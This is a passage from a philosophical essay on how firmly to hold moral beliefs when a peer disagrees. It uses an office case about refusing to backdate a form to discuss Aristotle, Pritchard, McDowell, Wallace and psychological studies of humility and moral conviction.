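The paradox assumes that Ruth cares only about having true beliefs. Aristotle noticed that people also hold on to their opinions because they enjoy it. In Book 7, chapter 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compares stubborn people with self-controlled people, who also stand by their decisions. Self-controlled people refuse to give in to passion and appetite but are sometimes easy to persuade, whereas stubborn people refuse to give in to argument, though many of them are led by pleasure. Opinionated people, who are one kind of stubborn person, delight in winning when nobody manages to persuade them and are pained if their decisions come to nothing, as decrees sometimes do. Aristotle concludes that they are more like the weak-willed person than the self-controlled one (1151b4–17).

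Aristotle suggests that a stubborn man, whom we tend to think of as having too much will, is giving in to the pleasure of not losing. Ruth can check herself by imagining that Daniel finds an honest way to save Martin's job. She should be delighted if she cares about honesty and about Martin. If her first feeling is annoyance that Daniel found it, she has been enjoying the contest. A little annoyance would not prove much, since hardly anyone likes losing an argument.

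Aristotle's distinction between passion and argument is harder to apply when somebody is in distress. Martin's tears might wear Ruth down without giving her any reason to sign. She might also learn from them that he has no savings and would lose his flat, which she ought to consider. So she should ask what she can learn from his distress, even if she is right not to give in to it.

Standing by a decision is not always good, and Aristotle's example is Neoptolemus in Sophocles' *Philoctetes*. The Greeks need the bow of Philoctetes, whom they abandoned on an island years before. Odysseus persuades the young Neoptolemus to get the bow by deceit. The trick works, but Neoptolemus cannot bear what he has done and gives the bow back. Aristotle says that Neoptolemus abandoned his resolution for the sake of pleasure, but a noble pleasure, because he found it noble to tell the truth (1151b17–22).

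Neoptolemus changes his mind because his character is sounder than his decision. Ruth would resemble him if she had promised on Monday to sign the form and then found that she couldn't write a false date. But Daniel could use the example too. Suppose Ruth sees Martin clearing his desk and can't go through with her refusal. Daniel would say that her kindness had finally overcome a bad resolution, while Helen might say that Ruth had been weak. We can't decide between them without knowing whether Ruth was right to sign, so the example can't settle the dispute about the form.

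Aristotle also had a method for dealing with opinions he disagreed with. In Book 7, chapter 1, he says he will set out how things appear, work through the difficulties, and try to vindicate all the respected opinions on the subject, or failing that, most of them and the most authoritative (1145b2–7). Respected opinions (*endoxa*) are those held by everyone, by most people or by the wise. One of them was Socrates' view that nobody acts against what he knows to be best. Aristotle thinks this plainly conflicts with how people seem to behave, but instead of dismissing it, he explains how desire can interfere with a person's knowledge and concludes that something like Socrates' position is true after all (1147b13–17).

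Ruth could treat Daniel's opinion in the same way. Plenty of sensible people think nobody should lose his job over a formality. If Ruth is right, she should be able to explain what is true in this opinion and where it goes wrong. Perhaps it justifies forgiving a late signature but not lying about when somebody signed. If all she can say is that Daniel is soft, she has not yet understood why he disagrees.

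The method is less useful when the respected opinions are themselves wrong, as they were about slavery in slave societies, including Aristotle's own. It also works better for general questions than for deciding what to do in a particular case by a deadline.

### Humility without losing confidence

Pritchard argues that Ruth can listen to Daniel with genuine humility and stay exactly as sure as she was. To show this, he compares three accounts of intellectual humility. He sets aside Driver's view that humble people underrate themselves, because an intellectual virtue could hardly consist in being wrong about oneself. On the accuracy account, humble people judge their abilities correctly and acknowledge their limitations. He prefers a "non-egotist" account, on which humble people are free of conceit and arrogance. Because they respect others and love the truth, they are open to other people's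 views and willing to consider contrary evidence and change their minds if it requires them to.

Pritchard objects to the accuracy account by imagining an exceptionally able person who knows that she makes mistakes, but far fewer than the people around her. Her opinion of herself is accurate, yet she might still be arrogant and dismiss whatever they say. Defenders of the account could answer that nobody who truly acknowledged her limitations would behave like that. Pritchard replies that they would then, in effect, have adopted his view.

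The non-egotist account requires Ruth to review her evidence and consider Daniel's reasons. She must revise her opinion if she finds a flaw in her thinking, but otherwise she may remain as confident as before. Pritchard limits this to considered beliefs, for which a person has thought about the reasons or could easily give some. If Daniel's questions showed that Ruth had no idea why backdating a form is wrong, she would usually be wise to become less sure until she had worked it out.

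Pritchard also distinguishes humility from open-mindedness. An open-minded person who has already heard the case for a view may decline to hear it again, but humility might require her to listen out of respect for the speaker. So Ruth might owe Daniel some of her time even if she suspects he will repeat himself.

Two years earlier, Pritchard had written about disagreement in a more conciliatory spirit. Carter and Pritchard imagine two equally skilled people, Reddy and Whitey, who have to dismantle a bomb by cutting 20 wires in the right order. Reddy thinks the red wire should be cut last, and Whitey thinks the white one should. If Reddy adopted Whitey's method, he would be humble to a fault. But if he kept using his own method just as before, they say we might well call him dangerously arrogant. They recommend that he become disposed to use his method in fewer situations. If Ruth followed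 similar advice, she would still refuse to backdate forms in plain cases but would stop relying on her judgement alone in cases like Martin's.

In *Virtuous Arguing With Conviction and Humility* (2025), Pritchard defends people who enter an argument believing the matter is already settled. They can seem dogmatic, and disrespectful towards the other person, because they appear to have closed their minds in advance. Pritchard agrees that dogmatism is a vice, but he argues that these people need not be dogmatic. He thinks a humble person may well argue with this kind of conviction.

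### Whether such openness is empty

Defenders of conciliatory views can object that openness is empty if it never changes anyone's beliefs. Pritchard considers the worry that a person who reflects without becoming less sure is only pretending to reflect. He replies that her reflection is sincere if it comes from a love of truth, and that it may well lead her to discover a mistake.

This is a good answer, because someone can be confident and still be willing to find out that she is wrong. Suppose Ruth is 90 per cent sure and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that discussing the case with Daniel will lower her confidence to 45 per cent. If her expectations are consistent, her confidence should average 95 per cent in the other nine cases out of ten. She can therefore be open to a large change of mind without being any less sure before the conversation.

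But a conciliatory critic can ask why Ruth is reviewing this belief in particular. She has hundreds of other considered moral beliefs she isn't reviewing, and she chose this one because Daniel rejects it. If his disagreement makes it more likely that she is mistaken, she should already be a little less sure. If it doesn't, she has no more reason to look for a mistake here than anywhere else. Pritchard could say that she does it out of respect for Daniel. That would explain why she chose this belief, but she would then be listening for his sake and not to find out whether she is wrong.

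If Ruth regards Daniel as her equal and treats his disagreement as a reason to check her work, she must give it some weight to be consistent, but she needs to count it only once. She became less sure when Daniel first disagreed with her, and regained her confidence when Helen and the others supported her. If he says on Wednesday that he still disagrees, she learns very little from that, so she can listen to his new argument without first lowering her confidence again.

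Ruth's record can also help show whether she is really open to objections. Suppose she and Daniel have disagreed on 20 unrelated questions, and he had a one in five chance of being right each time. The chance that he was wrong all 20 times is about 1 per cent. So if Ruth heard him out politely each time and never changed her mind, she probably wasn't taking in what he said.

Caravello (2018), in *Empathy, Open-Mindedness and Virtue in Argumentation*, sets a higher standard for listening. He describes open-mindedness as a mean between scepticism and dogmatism, and thinks it consists in skilfully imagining the other person's perspective. Ruth would fail at this if she kept telling Daniel that records must be true whatever the consequences, since that is what he disputes. She would do better to describe his view in terms he would accept, including why her refusal strikes him as cruel. Caravello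 also defends the equal weight view, but his advice about listening doesn't depend on it, because Ruth may understand exactly how the case looks to Daniel and still think he is wrong.

### How firm to be, and with whom

In *Intellectual Virtues* (2007), Robert Roberts and Jay Wood treat firmness as a virtue between rigidity and flabbiness. Carter and Pritchard report that Roberts and Wood use "intellectual flaccidity" for being too ready to overturn one's own outlook. A flabby Ruth would change her mind about the form after every conversation. Her final opinion would depend on whom she spoke to last, so she would be no more open to the truth than a firm Ruth.

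According to *Too humble for words*, Roberts and Wood understand intellectual humility as an unusually low concern for one's status relative to other people. On their account, firmness and humility can support each other. If Ruth doesn't care whether she or Daniel looks cleverer, she can admit a mistake without feeling humiliated, and she can keep disagreeing with him without worrying that she seems arrogant.

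In *Closed-mindedness and Arrogance*, Battaly thinks that dogmatism itself may sometimes be a virtue. She defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, such as evidence, sources and questions. A detective investigating an ordinary break-in is not closed-minded if she ignores the possibility that David Bowie's ghost did it, because that option is not relevant. On Battaly's definition, someone is dogmatic if she will not engage seriously with relevant alternatives to a belief she already holds, or engages with them but is unwilling to revise the belief.

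Battaly's main example is Daryl Davis, a black musician who has befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan and gradually persuaded about two dozen of them to leave. Davis listens to them and answers their claims with evidence. He does not assume they are monsters or that he can convert them quickly. But he is unwilling to revise his belief that, in her words, "people are people". She concludes that he is dogmatic without being arrogant. She suggests his dogmatism might even be virtuous, since it helps other people give up false beliefs and comes from a desire to spread true ones.

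Davis is surely right not to treat that belief as negotiable, but "dogmatic" seems the wrong word for him. A person may be unwilling to revise a belief because she is sure she will never have good reason to, or because she would keep it even if she did. Davis's behaviour shows only the first. He hears every argument the Klansmen have and finds no good reason to change his mind, so he is firm rather than dogmatic.

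Ruth cannot treat every moral belief as Davis treats his. If Victor tells her that only fools keep honest records, she may discuss the claim with him without seriously considering that he might be right. Her verdict on Martin's form is much less secure, because it concerns a single unusual case that honest colleagues have disagreed about.

Sometimes it is reasonable not to engage at all. Battaly imagines Sally, a scientist who won't debate people who think the Earth is flat because she has more important research to do, and Ali, the leader of an activist movement, who won't debate white supremacists because she fears it would make their views look respectable. Battaly counts both as closed-minded but not arrogant, and thinks they would be right to refuse in some cases. In *Some Limits to Arguing Virtuously*, Bowell (2021) also considers whether virtuous argument has limits when the other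 person denies established facts or makes bigoted claims. Ruth can't offer either excuse to Daniel, because he is not asking her to give a platform to bigots, and an hour is not much time to give when Martin's job is at stake.

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that we have less duty to engage with objections than people often suppose. We can know that an argument is misleading even if every step looks right. For example, most people who see a proof that 1 equals 2 do not notice that it divides by zero, but they still know it is wrong. Fantl thinks we should not be willing to lose confidence because of an argument we know is misleading, so we should not engage with it open-mindedly. He adds that engaging with a closed mind can be manipulative or ineffective, so it is sometimes better not to engage at all.

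Fantl's view implies that listening politely can be misleading. If Ruth has decided that nothing Daniel says will change her mind but nods through an hour of argument, he may think he has a chance of persuading her. It would be more honest to tell him that she will explain her decision but not reconsider it.

But she should be slow to put herself in that position. Everyone's experience of arithmetic counts against the proof that 1 equals 2, whereas Ruth has only her own judgement and that of a few colleagues, none of whom has heard Daniel's new argument. Aristotle likewise says in the *Topics* that not every question deserves debate. People who wonder whether they should honour the gods and love their parents need punishment, he writes, and people who wonder whether snow is white need to look (105a3–7). Ruth can check the date on Martin's form by looking, but what she should do about it is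 open to argument.

### Telling firmness from its imitations

The table compares firmness with four traits that people may confuse with it or fall into while trying to be firm. It describes typical cases, and one person can have several of these traits at once.

| Trait | Main motive | Handling of new reasons | Treatment of the dissenter | What would change the person's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
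| Firmness | To judge truly and act well | Considers them fairly, even when expecting them to fail | As someone who may have noticed something | A good reason, but not mere pressure |
| Dogmatism | To keep the belief, perhaps from fear, loyalty or habit | Avoids them or explains them away | As a source of error | Very little, as long as the motive for keeping the belief remains |
| Stubbornness | To win, or at least not to back down | Looks for a reply before considering whether they are true | As an opponent | A way to give in without seeming to lose |
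| Vanity | To keep a high opinion of oneself | May welcome them, but overrates one's own ability to assess them | As an audience or an inferior | Flattery, or a chance to take credit for the new view |
| Spinelessness | To be liked or left in peace | Gives way without checking whether they are any good | As someone to placate | Repetition, displeasure or a more forceful speaker |

Suppose Daniel makes a new argument, that the form asks for the date of approval, not the date of signature, and that Martin approved the payment aloud on 30 March. If so, 30 March might be the true date. A firm Ruth would read the form again, check the rules on spoken approval and ask who heard Martin give it. A dogmatic Ruth would call the argument a technicality and leave the form in the drawer. A stubborn Ruth would read the form, see that Daniel might be right, and complain that he should have mentioned it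 on Monday.

A vain Ruth might enjoy the discussion and then trust her memory of the rules over the printed copy. She might also change her mind at once, pleased with herself for seeing the point so quickly. *Stubborn Fools and the Arrogantly Open-minded* (Callahan, 2025) argues that intellectual arrogance differs from holding on to one's beliefs with too much confidence, so giving way would not by itself show that Ruth was humble. A spineless Ruth would sign before checking anything, because Daniel looked so hopeful.

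If the form turns out to require the date of signature, the firm Ruth will refuse again. Daniel may then think she never meant to listen, unless she shows him the wording and tells him what she checked.

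## What one owes in reasons to people who do not see it

Ruth can show Daniel what the form asks for by pointing to the wording. When he asks why a false date matters more than Martin's job, she has nothing similar to point to, so she has to give him reasons. Some critics of Aristotelian ethics think its followers soon run out of reasons and start finding fault with people's characters instead.

### Why Ruth cannot just state a rule

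The criticism starts from the claim that virtue is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules captures everything it requires. McDowell finds this idea in Aristotle's warning that ethical generalisations hold only for the most part. McDowell argues that however subtle a person's moral code was, she would eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. This need not mean she had changed her mind, because the code might never have fully expressed what she thought.

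Suppose Ruth tells Daniel that nobody should put a false date on a record others rely on. He asks about a parish clerk in an occupied country who backdates a baptism certificate to save a family from deportation. Ruth thinks the clerk did right, so she adds an exception for records that serve persecution. Daniel then asks about a woman who runs a refuge and misdates the register so that a violent husband cannot work out when his wife arrived. Ruth accepts that exception too. She recognises each exception when she hears it but could not have listed them all in advance.

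In hard cases, McDowell says, one person in such an argument runs out of reasons before the other is convinced, and says "You simply aren't seeing it" or "But don't you see?" He thinks she may still be finding out something about the case, even if she has no complete rule in mind that she can't yet put into words. A critic might object that without such a rule, she is only deciding what to say about the case. McDowell answers that pupils learn a concept from a few examples and some talk about why each one counts, and then apply it correctly to new cases. He admits that this is remarkable, but thinks it would be no less remarkable if they had somehow guessed a universal formula that their teacher could not state either.

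McDowell's view also makes it easier to explain how Ruth and Daniel can disagree. If a formula fixed the meaning of "honest" and Daniel rejected it, he would be using the word in a different sense, and they wouldn't be disagreeing about honesty. Without a formula, they can both be talking about honesty, and one of them can be wrong about it. But Daniel can also tell Ruth that *she* isn't seeing it, and neither remark gives the other person anything to examine.

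### Schneewind's charge

*The Misfortunes of Virtue* (Schneewind 1990) argues that an Aristotelian theory is unhelpful when people have to settle serious disagreements as equals. Schneewind thinks the natural-law theory of the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius suits that situation better. He objects that an Aristotelian theory "must treat disagreement with the virtuous agent as showing a flaw of character" and encourages each side "to impugn the character of the other rather than listen to the other's case" (quoted in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, review of *Essays on the History of Moral Philosophy*).

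The complaint about flaws is partly right. On McDowell's account, if the form requires a refusal and Daniel cannot see it, he falls short of virtue in the strict sense. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that full virtue is rare and that most people who are fairly virtuous still have blind spots. A blind spot may come from inexperience, as it might for Tom the trainee, and need not be blameworthy. Ruth still cannot assume that *she* is the virtuous agent.

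Schneewind also objects to how people will behave if they believe the theory, and the temptation he identifies is real. If Ruth and Daniel had both been reading Aristotle, she could call him soft and he could call her cold. Each could then explain the disagreement by the other's character and upbringing, without looking at the form again or mentioning the auditors.

### Wallace on principles and connoisseurs

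Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, explains more fully what an Aristotelian may be unable to offer. He contrasts two models of moral reasoning. In one, a person reasons from a principle or procedure that she could state before knowing the details of the case. Under Kant's categorical imperative, for example, she considers whether she could will that everybody act on her maxim, the principle behind what she proposes to do. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, another example, appeals to our desire to justify our actions to others on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

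McDowell suggests that people would have to apply such principles mechanically, but Wallace considers this a caricature. The categorical imperative may require Ruth to be helpful, but she still needs judgement and imagination to work out what would help Martin.

The other model is Wallace's reconstruction of McDowell's view. Wallace first rejects a version on which the virtuous person simply sees the right thing to do and has no further reason to give. He rejects it because we expect people to be able to defend their answers to complicated moral questions. His example is a driver who stops to help a stranger push a car out of a snow bank. This is admirable if she is on her way home to watch the news, but not if she is taking a badly injured friend to hospital. She may not think about the difference at the time, and may have no general principle that covers it. But if asked, she should be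 able to point to a morally significant difference. If she can't, we have reason to doubt that she is guiding her life rationally.

Wallace therefore suggests that McDowell's virtuous person is more like a wine connoisseur, who can say what makes a particular claret good although no principles explain what makes every good wine good. Her reasons are specific to the case, and she needs a trained palate to find them. Similarly, Ruth could tell Daniel that this date matters because the auditors are checking whether approvals came on time, without claiming that every false date matters.

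Daniel can challenge a reason like that, but a stated principle would give him more to challenge. He could look for counterexamples, as he did with the parish clerk, deny that the principle covers Martin's form, or show that Ruth broke it last year for a senior partner. If all her reasons are specific to one case, she can answer each awkward comparison by saying that the other case was different. She may be right every time, but someone making excuses could say the same.

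Wallace sees two potential problems with the connoisseur model, though he considers neither decisive. One is disagreement. If experienced tasters differed widely about which wines were good, we would doubt that their palates were detecting quality. Wallace thinks that in modern societies, people who believe they have good moral reasons differ widely about matters like how much to give to charity or whether to sacrifice part of a career to help a friend. This gives us less reason to think that moral connoisseurs can tell what is right.

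McDowell could reply that people agree within smaller moral communities, and that the model applies inside each one. But this leads to Wallace's other problem, that virtue becomes esoteric. A person with no experience of wine cannot appreciate a fine claret, but nobody says he ought to. Similarly, if only members of Ruth's community can appreciate her reasons, it is unclear why those reasons should matter to anyone else. Yet most of us think moral demands apply even to people who are not already virtuous. Aristotle could say that the wise person perfects the rational nature we all share, but McDowell does not base his ethics on that idea.

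Disagreement is a less serious problem for Ruth than Wallace's examples suggest, because she and Daniel agree about so many other cases of dishonesty and cruelty. But that agreement gives less support to either of their verdicts on Martin's form, because they disagree about it.

The worry about esotericism is more serious, because McDowell sometimes seems to accept it. Wallace reports McDowell's view that it is generally too late to reason with someone whose upbringing has not made him virtuous, and that such a person needs something like "conversion". If Ruth thought of Daniel this way, she would have no reason to keep arguing. But McDowell is describing people who are indifferent to ethics, and Daniel argues with her because he cares about Martin.

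Kantians can be dismissive too. As Wallace explains, they traditionally hold that someone who fails to act morally is being irrational, which McDowell denies. Daniel might feel no more respected if Ruth called him irrational instead of callous. Still, a Kantian who says Daniel has reasoned badly ought to be able to show him where, and he can then check whether she is right.

### Clarke's reply

Clarke (2010), in *Virtue and disagreement*, defends the Aristotelians against the charge of dismissiveness. She agrees that the charge would be devastating if true, because people need a mature way of responding to disagreement, and she grants that some features of the Aristotelian account invite the charge. But she argues that the critics have overlooked two other features that make the criticism "entirely unwarranted". She thinks a more promising objection is that the account does too little to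 help people resolve their disputes.

McDowell's article gives her verdict some support. He warns against assuming that a person either sees a case correctly at a glance or is "unreachable by argument". Someone who asks "Don't you see?" can go on to describe the case to bring out what she has noticed, or discuss the point of the concept in dispute. Such arguments do not compel agreement as a proof does, but McDowell insists they are still appeals to reason. He adds that it can take effort to see a case correctly oneself. So an Aristotelian Ruth has to do more than announce what she sees, and she has reason to wonder whether she has tried hard enough to see the case correctly.

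This is a good answer to the claim that Aristotelians *must* be dismissive, but a weaker one to the worry that their theory makes dismissiveness easy, because McDowell says that Ruth *can* go on giving reasons but doesn't say how many she owes Daniel before she may stop. So "entirely unwarranted" seems a little too strong. Whether Ruth is dismissive of Daniel depends on what she does after telling him that he isn't seeing it.

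### What Ruth can offer instead of a rule

Ruth could start by describing the request differently from Daniel, who has been calling it "tidying up a date". She might say that the two signatures show the auditors when somebody checked the payment, and that by signing, she and Martin would be telling them something untrue. Daniel can test this by asking what auditors use the date for. If she said "fraud" instead, he would have less to test, because the word already implies that signing would be wrong. He can offer his own description, that a man would lose his livelihood because he was a week late with a harmless form. Both descriptions are accurate, so Ruth and Daniel should each be able to say why the other's leaves out something important.

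Comparisons can show which features of a case someone is relying on. Ruth might ask Daniel whether a nurse who gave the right medicine an hour late could write down the scheduled time. If he says no because the next dose depends on the time, he accepts that a false entry can be wrong even when the treatment was proper, and Ruth can argue that the auditors similarly depend on Martin's date. Daniel could answer that a mistimed dose might kill the patient, whereas a week's delay in March endangers nobody. He might then ask about a host who tells a guest that dinner was no trouble. Ruth would have to explain why she allows that falsehood, perhaps by saying that nobody treats the remark as a record of the cooking.

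Neither Daniel nor Ruth has stated a complete rule, but they have learned that he does not think harmless treatment excuses every false record and that she does not object to every falsehood. They now disagree about how much it matters that the auditors rely on this record.

Ruth can also use precedents, although they show what people did, and those people may have been wrong. Perhaps a clerk named Priya signed a form late two years ago, gave the true date and accepted a formal warning. If Ruth backdates Martin's form, Priya will have been treated worse for being honest. Daniel can check the file and may find that Priya had no earlier warnings, so she was never in danger of losing her job. He may also find that a partner's late form went through without comment. A backdated form would still be false, but this would support his complaint that the firm is strict only with junior staff, and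 Ruth could no longer cite Priya as an example of how it treats everyone.

Finally, she can ask what each choice would be like for the people it affects. An auditor who found out about the false date might doubt the firm's other dates. Priya might conclude that she had been foolish to tell the truth. Martin would have to tell his children that he had lost his job, and he might remember for years that Ruth could have prevented it. Ruth should not rely only on her imagination, since she will find it easier to imagine the auditor's annoyance than Martin's fear. She can ask an auditor, without naming anyone, how he would treat a late form with an explanatory note. If he says that he sees dozens every year and rarely reports them, Ruth and Daniel may disagree less than they thought.

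Ruth and Daniel can each use these reasons to try to change the other's mind. She should therefore give the reasons that actually persuaded her, even if others would sound better. If she talks only about Priya when her real objection is to lying to the auditors, he could refute everything she says and she would still refuse to sign.

### Where these reasons run out

Even if all this goes well, Daniel may agree that the date is false, that the auditors rely on it and that Priya would have a grievance, and still think saving Martin's job matters more. Ruth may agree with everything he says about Martin and still think it does not justify the lie. Each has understood the other's case and neither has been dismissive, but they have no further comparison that both would accept as decisive.

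Clarke's more promising objection applies here. It differs from Schneewind's, since people can listen to each other with great respect and still not settle anything. McDowell can say that Ruth's arguments were appeals to reason even though they failed to persuade Daniel. But Daniel's were too, and McDowell's account does not include a way for them to find out whose arguments were better.

Legal philosophers face a similar problem, because courts must reach decisions even when judges disagree. In *Does virtue deepen disagreement in law?*, Amaya considers the objection that a virtue theory of legal reasoning leaves room only for deep disagreement, which has no rational resolution. In such disagreements, people also dispute which methods, evidence or principles could settle the question. She rejects the objection and suggests that some virtues can help judges and other legal decision-makers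 deal productively even with deep disagreement.

Ruth and Daniel's disagreement is not that deep. They agree that an email proving when Martin signed would matter, and so would the auditor's answer. Patience and fairness can help them find such evidence and avoid quarrelling about things they agree on. But even with all the evidence, being patient and fair may not be enough for them to work out how to weigh a false record against a man's job. A court can end its case by a vote, and Ruth can decide what happens to the form, but that authority does not make either of them right, just as it does not make the baseball manager right.

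### Whether a procedure would do better

Wallace thinks the search for general principles or procedures suits a society whose members disagree because, "if it could be completed", it would provide a framework for pursuing disagreements and, as far as possible, resolving them. Ruth and Daniel can test his suggestion by trying two procedures on Martin's form.

The Kantian argument against backdating the form requires asking what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim of backdating to avoid serious trouble. Suppose that 25 of the firm's forms truthfully carry one of the last two dates in March, and that another 15 people signed late and would be in serious trouble for it. If all 15 chose one of those dates, 15 of the 40 forms bearing them (37.5 per cent) would be false. Auditors who knew this would stop trusting the dates, so backdating would no longer protect anyone and the maxim would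 defeat itself.

Daniel can reply that his maxim is narrower and covers only people who would lose their jobs over a harmless slip. If Martin is the only one, 1 form in 26 would be false, and the auditors might go on trusting the rest. The result now depends on which maxim correctly describes the act. Wallace acknowledges that identifying a person's maxim is far from mechanical, so Ruth and Daniel still need the judgement they hoped the procedure would replace.

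Under Scanlon's contractualism, Daniel and Ruth must consider the objections of the people who would have to live with a principle. Daniel proposes that employees may backdate a record when the payment was proper, nobody lost money and someone would lose his job if the true date were given. The auditors could object that they would be vouching for dates they had no reason to believe, and Priya could object that she had lost out by being honest. Ruth proposes that employees must always give the true date but may explain it. Martin could object that he would lose his livelihood, which is a greater loss than an auditor's or Priya's.

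Ruth can answer that Martin's strongest complaint is against the penalty. He could reasonably reject a policy of dismissing people for a harmless delay, but it does not follow that he could reasonably reject a requirement to tell the truth about the delay. This is progress, since Ruth and Daniel both think the penalty is too harsh and can tell the partners so. Daniel may still say that while the penalty stands, nobody could reasonably expect Martin to accept the requirement. To answer him, they have to decide what "reasonably" means here, and they will probably disagree for the same reasons as before.

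They could also disagree about which procedure to use. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good and harm they do, might tell Ruth to sign. Wallace finds Kantian and contractualist approaches more promising than utilitarianism, but Daniel may not. Procedures give people something more definite to contest than McDowell's account does, and can help them locate a disagreement more exactly, but they don't settle the one in Martin's case.

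An Aristotelian can still use principles. Wallace thinks that people who reason from principles need a connoisseur's judgement to apply them well, and Ruth can start from that kind of judgement and add principles to it. Even if she does not believe that Scanlon's procedure defines what is right, she can learn from it that she has been defending the true date and the firm's penalty as if they were one thing.

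She also owes an explanation to Martin, who has more at stake than Daniel and may be in no state to argue. She should tell him before Thursday that she won't sign a false date because the auditors would rely on it. She should also tell him that she thinks dismissal would be unjust and that she will say so to the partners in writing. He may not accept her reason for refusing, but he will be able to dispute it, and he will know what she is prepared to do for him.

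## What psychological studies find about firmness and humility

Kelly thought it would be cowardly to give way to a roomful of unpersuasive critics, and Feldman thought it stubborn to keep a belief against an equally forceful insight. These are partly claims about character, so researchers can partly test them by studying whether people who favour giving way tend to be humble or timid, and whether people who favour holding firm tend to be brave or closed-minded. Psychologists have also measured the effects of strong moral conviction on people when a group disagrees with them.

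### Who favours giving way

The philosophers James Beebe and Jonathan Matheson gave 200 American undergraduates five short cases about epistemic peers who disagree. In two, the students imagined disagreeing with a friend, once about a restaurant bill and once about which horse won a close race. In two others, art experts disagree about whether a painting is a fake, and sports fans disagree about the year a player became an all-star. In the last, Gillian grows up in a town where everyone shares her religion, then moves with her family to a city, where she meets children outside that religion who seem as intelligent and open-minded as she is.

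For each case, the students chose one of four responses for the person: keep the belief just as strongly, keep it less strongly, become agnostic, or switch to the other side's belief. They also rated how much reason the disagreement gave the person to question their original judgement.

In four cases, the most popular answer was to keep the belief but hold it less strongly. In Gillian's case, the most popular answer was to hold the belief just as strongly, although her case scored only a little lower overall. The typical student therefore favoured a mild conciliatory view rather than the equal weight view.

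The students also filled in three questionnaires on intellectual humility. One has 22 statements, including "I am open to revising my important beliefs in the face of new information." Another has six, mostly about questioning one's own opinions and valuing different ones. The third has 12 about acknowledging one's limitations, for instance by quickly admitting a mistake. Students who favoured giving way scored higher on the first two but not on the third.

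In the longest questionnaire, only the part about openness to revising one's views was related to support for giving way, with a correlation of 0.31. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of students with above-average openness would also show above-average support for giving way, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The part about respecting other people's viewpoints showed no significant relation. This fits Pritchard's view that a humble person can respect a dissenter without becoming less sure.

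In the third questionnaire, students who said that a weakness in one area made them doubt their abilities in others were, surprisingly, more inclined to give way. The questionnaire's designers count that answer against a person, as a sign of thinking too little of oneself, but Beebe and Matheson suspect that it may show a proper awareness of one's fallibility. If the designers are right, some of the students' willingness to give way came from what Aristotle called undue humility.

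### Courage, grit and open-mindedness

To test the charge of spinelessness, Beebe and Matheson gave the same students a courage questionnaire, which included questions about whether they would endure pain for their beliefs and whether social pressure would stop them from doing the right thing. The correlation between courage and favouring the steadfast response was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

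Steadfast students did score slightly higher on grit, or perseverance towards long-term goals, with a correlation of 0.16. But grittier students were also less open to revising their views, so their perseverance may have had little to do with evidence. The link with grit disappeared in a second study of 202 people recruited online. The link between giving way and humility recurred but was weaker. People who favoured holding firm also scored lower on a scale of actively open-minded thinking, which includes questions such as whether changing your mind is a sign of weakness. Beebe and Matheson conclude that the conciliatory response looks more virtuous.

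The result about courage is less surprising than it seems, because the questionnaire is about how people would act under threat, while the cases are about what someone should believe. Ruth could become less sure that backdating is wrong and still refuse to sign while the whole office glares at her. So the finding counts against the idea that people who favour conciliation are generally cowards, but it doesn't show whether someone who gives way in a particular argument, like Kelly after his imaginary talk, does so out of cowardice.

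The scoring is also a problem because students earned the highest score for saying that the person should switch to the other side's belief. This is more than the equal weight view requires of someone who disagrees with a single peer. A student who was too ready to give in would therefore score as more conciliatory than one who followed the equal weight view exactly.

The humility questionnaires also don't directly cover higher-order evidence, the point on which philosophers disagree, as Beebe and Matheson acknowledge. When they analysed the answers for underlying traits, they found that humility and support for giving way were distinct. They compare the two to depression and anxiety, which are different conditions but often occur together.

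The choice of cases matters most for Ruth, because only Gillian's touches a deep conviction and none is a moral dispute. Beebe and Matheson suggest that some people regard faith as separate from reason, which would explain why they thought Gillian could ignore the other children. Nobody defends refusing to backdate a form by saying that the refusal is separate from reason, so we can't infer from Gillian's case what the students would have told Ruth.

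All the traits were also self-reported, and Tappin and McKay found that people tend to flatter themselves about their morals. Cardiff University's *Am I Humble?* describes several studies in which people seemed to judge their own intellectual humility on quite different information from what their peers used, so a student who calls himself open to correction may not seem that way to his flatmates.

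Even perfect measurements would not settle when a virtuous person may hold firm. If every humble person gave way to every peer who disagreed, they might be responding correctly to evidence of their own mistakes, or they might be giving way too often. The correlation would fit both possibilities, so we would need an argument to decide between them.

### Interviews with moral exemplars

For *Some Do Care* (1992), Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans of outstanding character who had spent many years working on problems such as civil rights, poverty and peace. Their life stories shared certainty, a positive outlook, and a sense that their identity and moral goals were one. Yet their goals had also changed over the years under the influence of others.

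The exemplars seem to have been certain of what mattered but willing to learn what it required of them. This combination fits the Aristotelian view of virtue very well. Ruth would resemble them if she never doubted that records should be honest but let Daniel teach her something about how the firm treats its clerks.

However, Colby and Damon had selected people partly for humility. Twenty-two philosophers, theologians, historians and other scholars helped them draw up five criteria, the fifth of which was realistic humility about one's own importance relative to the world at large. On the website Spirituality & Practice, Damon and Colby explain that the most important purpose of the humility criterion was to help distinguish exemplars from fanatics.

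This weakens the finding considerably. Suppose 1,000 people have devoted their lives to a cause with complete certainty, and 900 of them are fanatics. Researchers who screened out the fanatics would interview only the other 100. They could truthfully report that everyone they interviewed was both certain and humble, even though nine in ten people who were equally certain lacked humility.

The selection criteria probably also favoured people who were certain. They included a sustained commitment to moral ideals and a willingness to risk one's own interests for them, according to Polat's *I and Mine*. Someone who often wondered whether her cause was right would have been less likely to qualify.

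The exemplars' openness to new goals was not simply a product of how Colby and Damon chose them. The humility criterion was about self-importance, and a person can care little about her own importance and still never change her mind. The interviews also show that a person can combine certainty with humility for decades, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the exemplars' certainty came from seeing clearly. The scholars also had to rely on their own moral opinions about which ideals deserved respect, so an equally sincere campaigner for a cause they found repugnant would not have qualified.

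### What moral conviction does under pressure

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues study moral conviction in people who were not selected for their virtue. They define it as "a strong and absolute belief that something is right or wrong". A strong attitude is not always a moral conviction. Someone may be revolted by eating insects, and care a great deal about never doing it, without thinking it is wrong for others to eat them.

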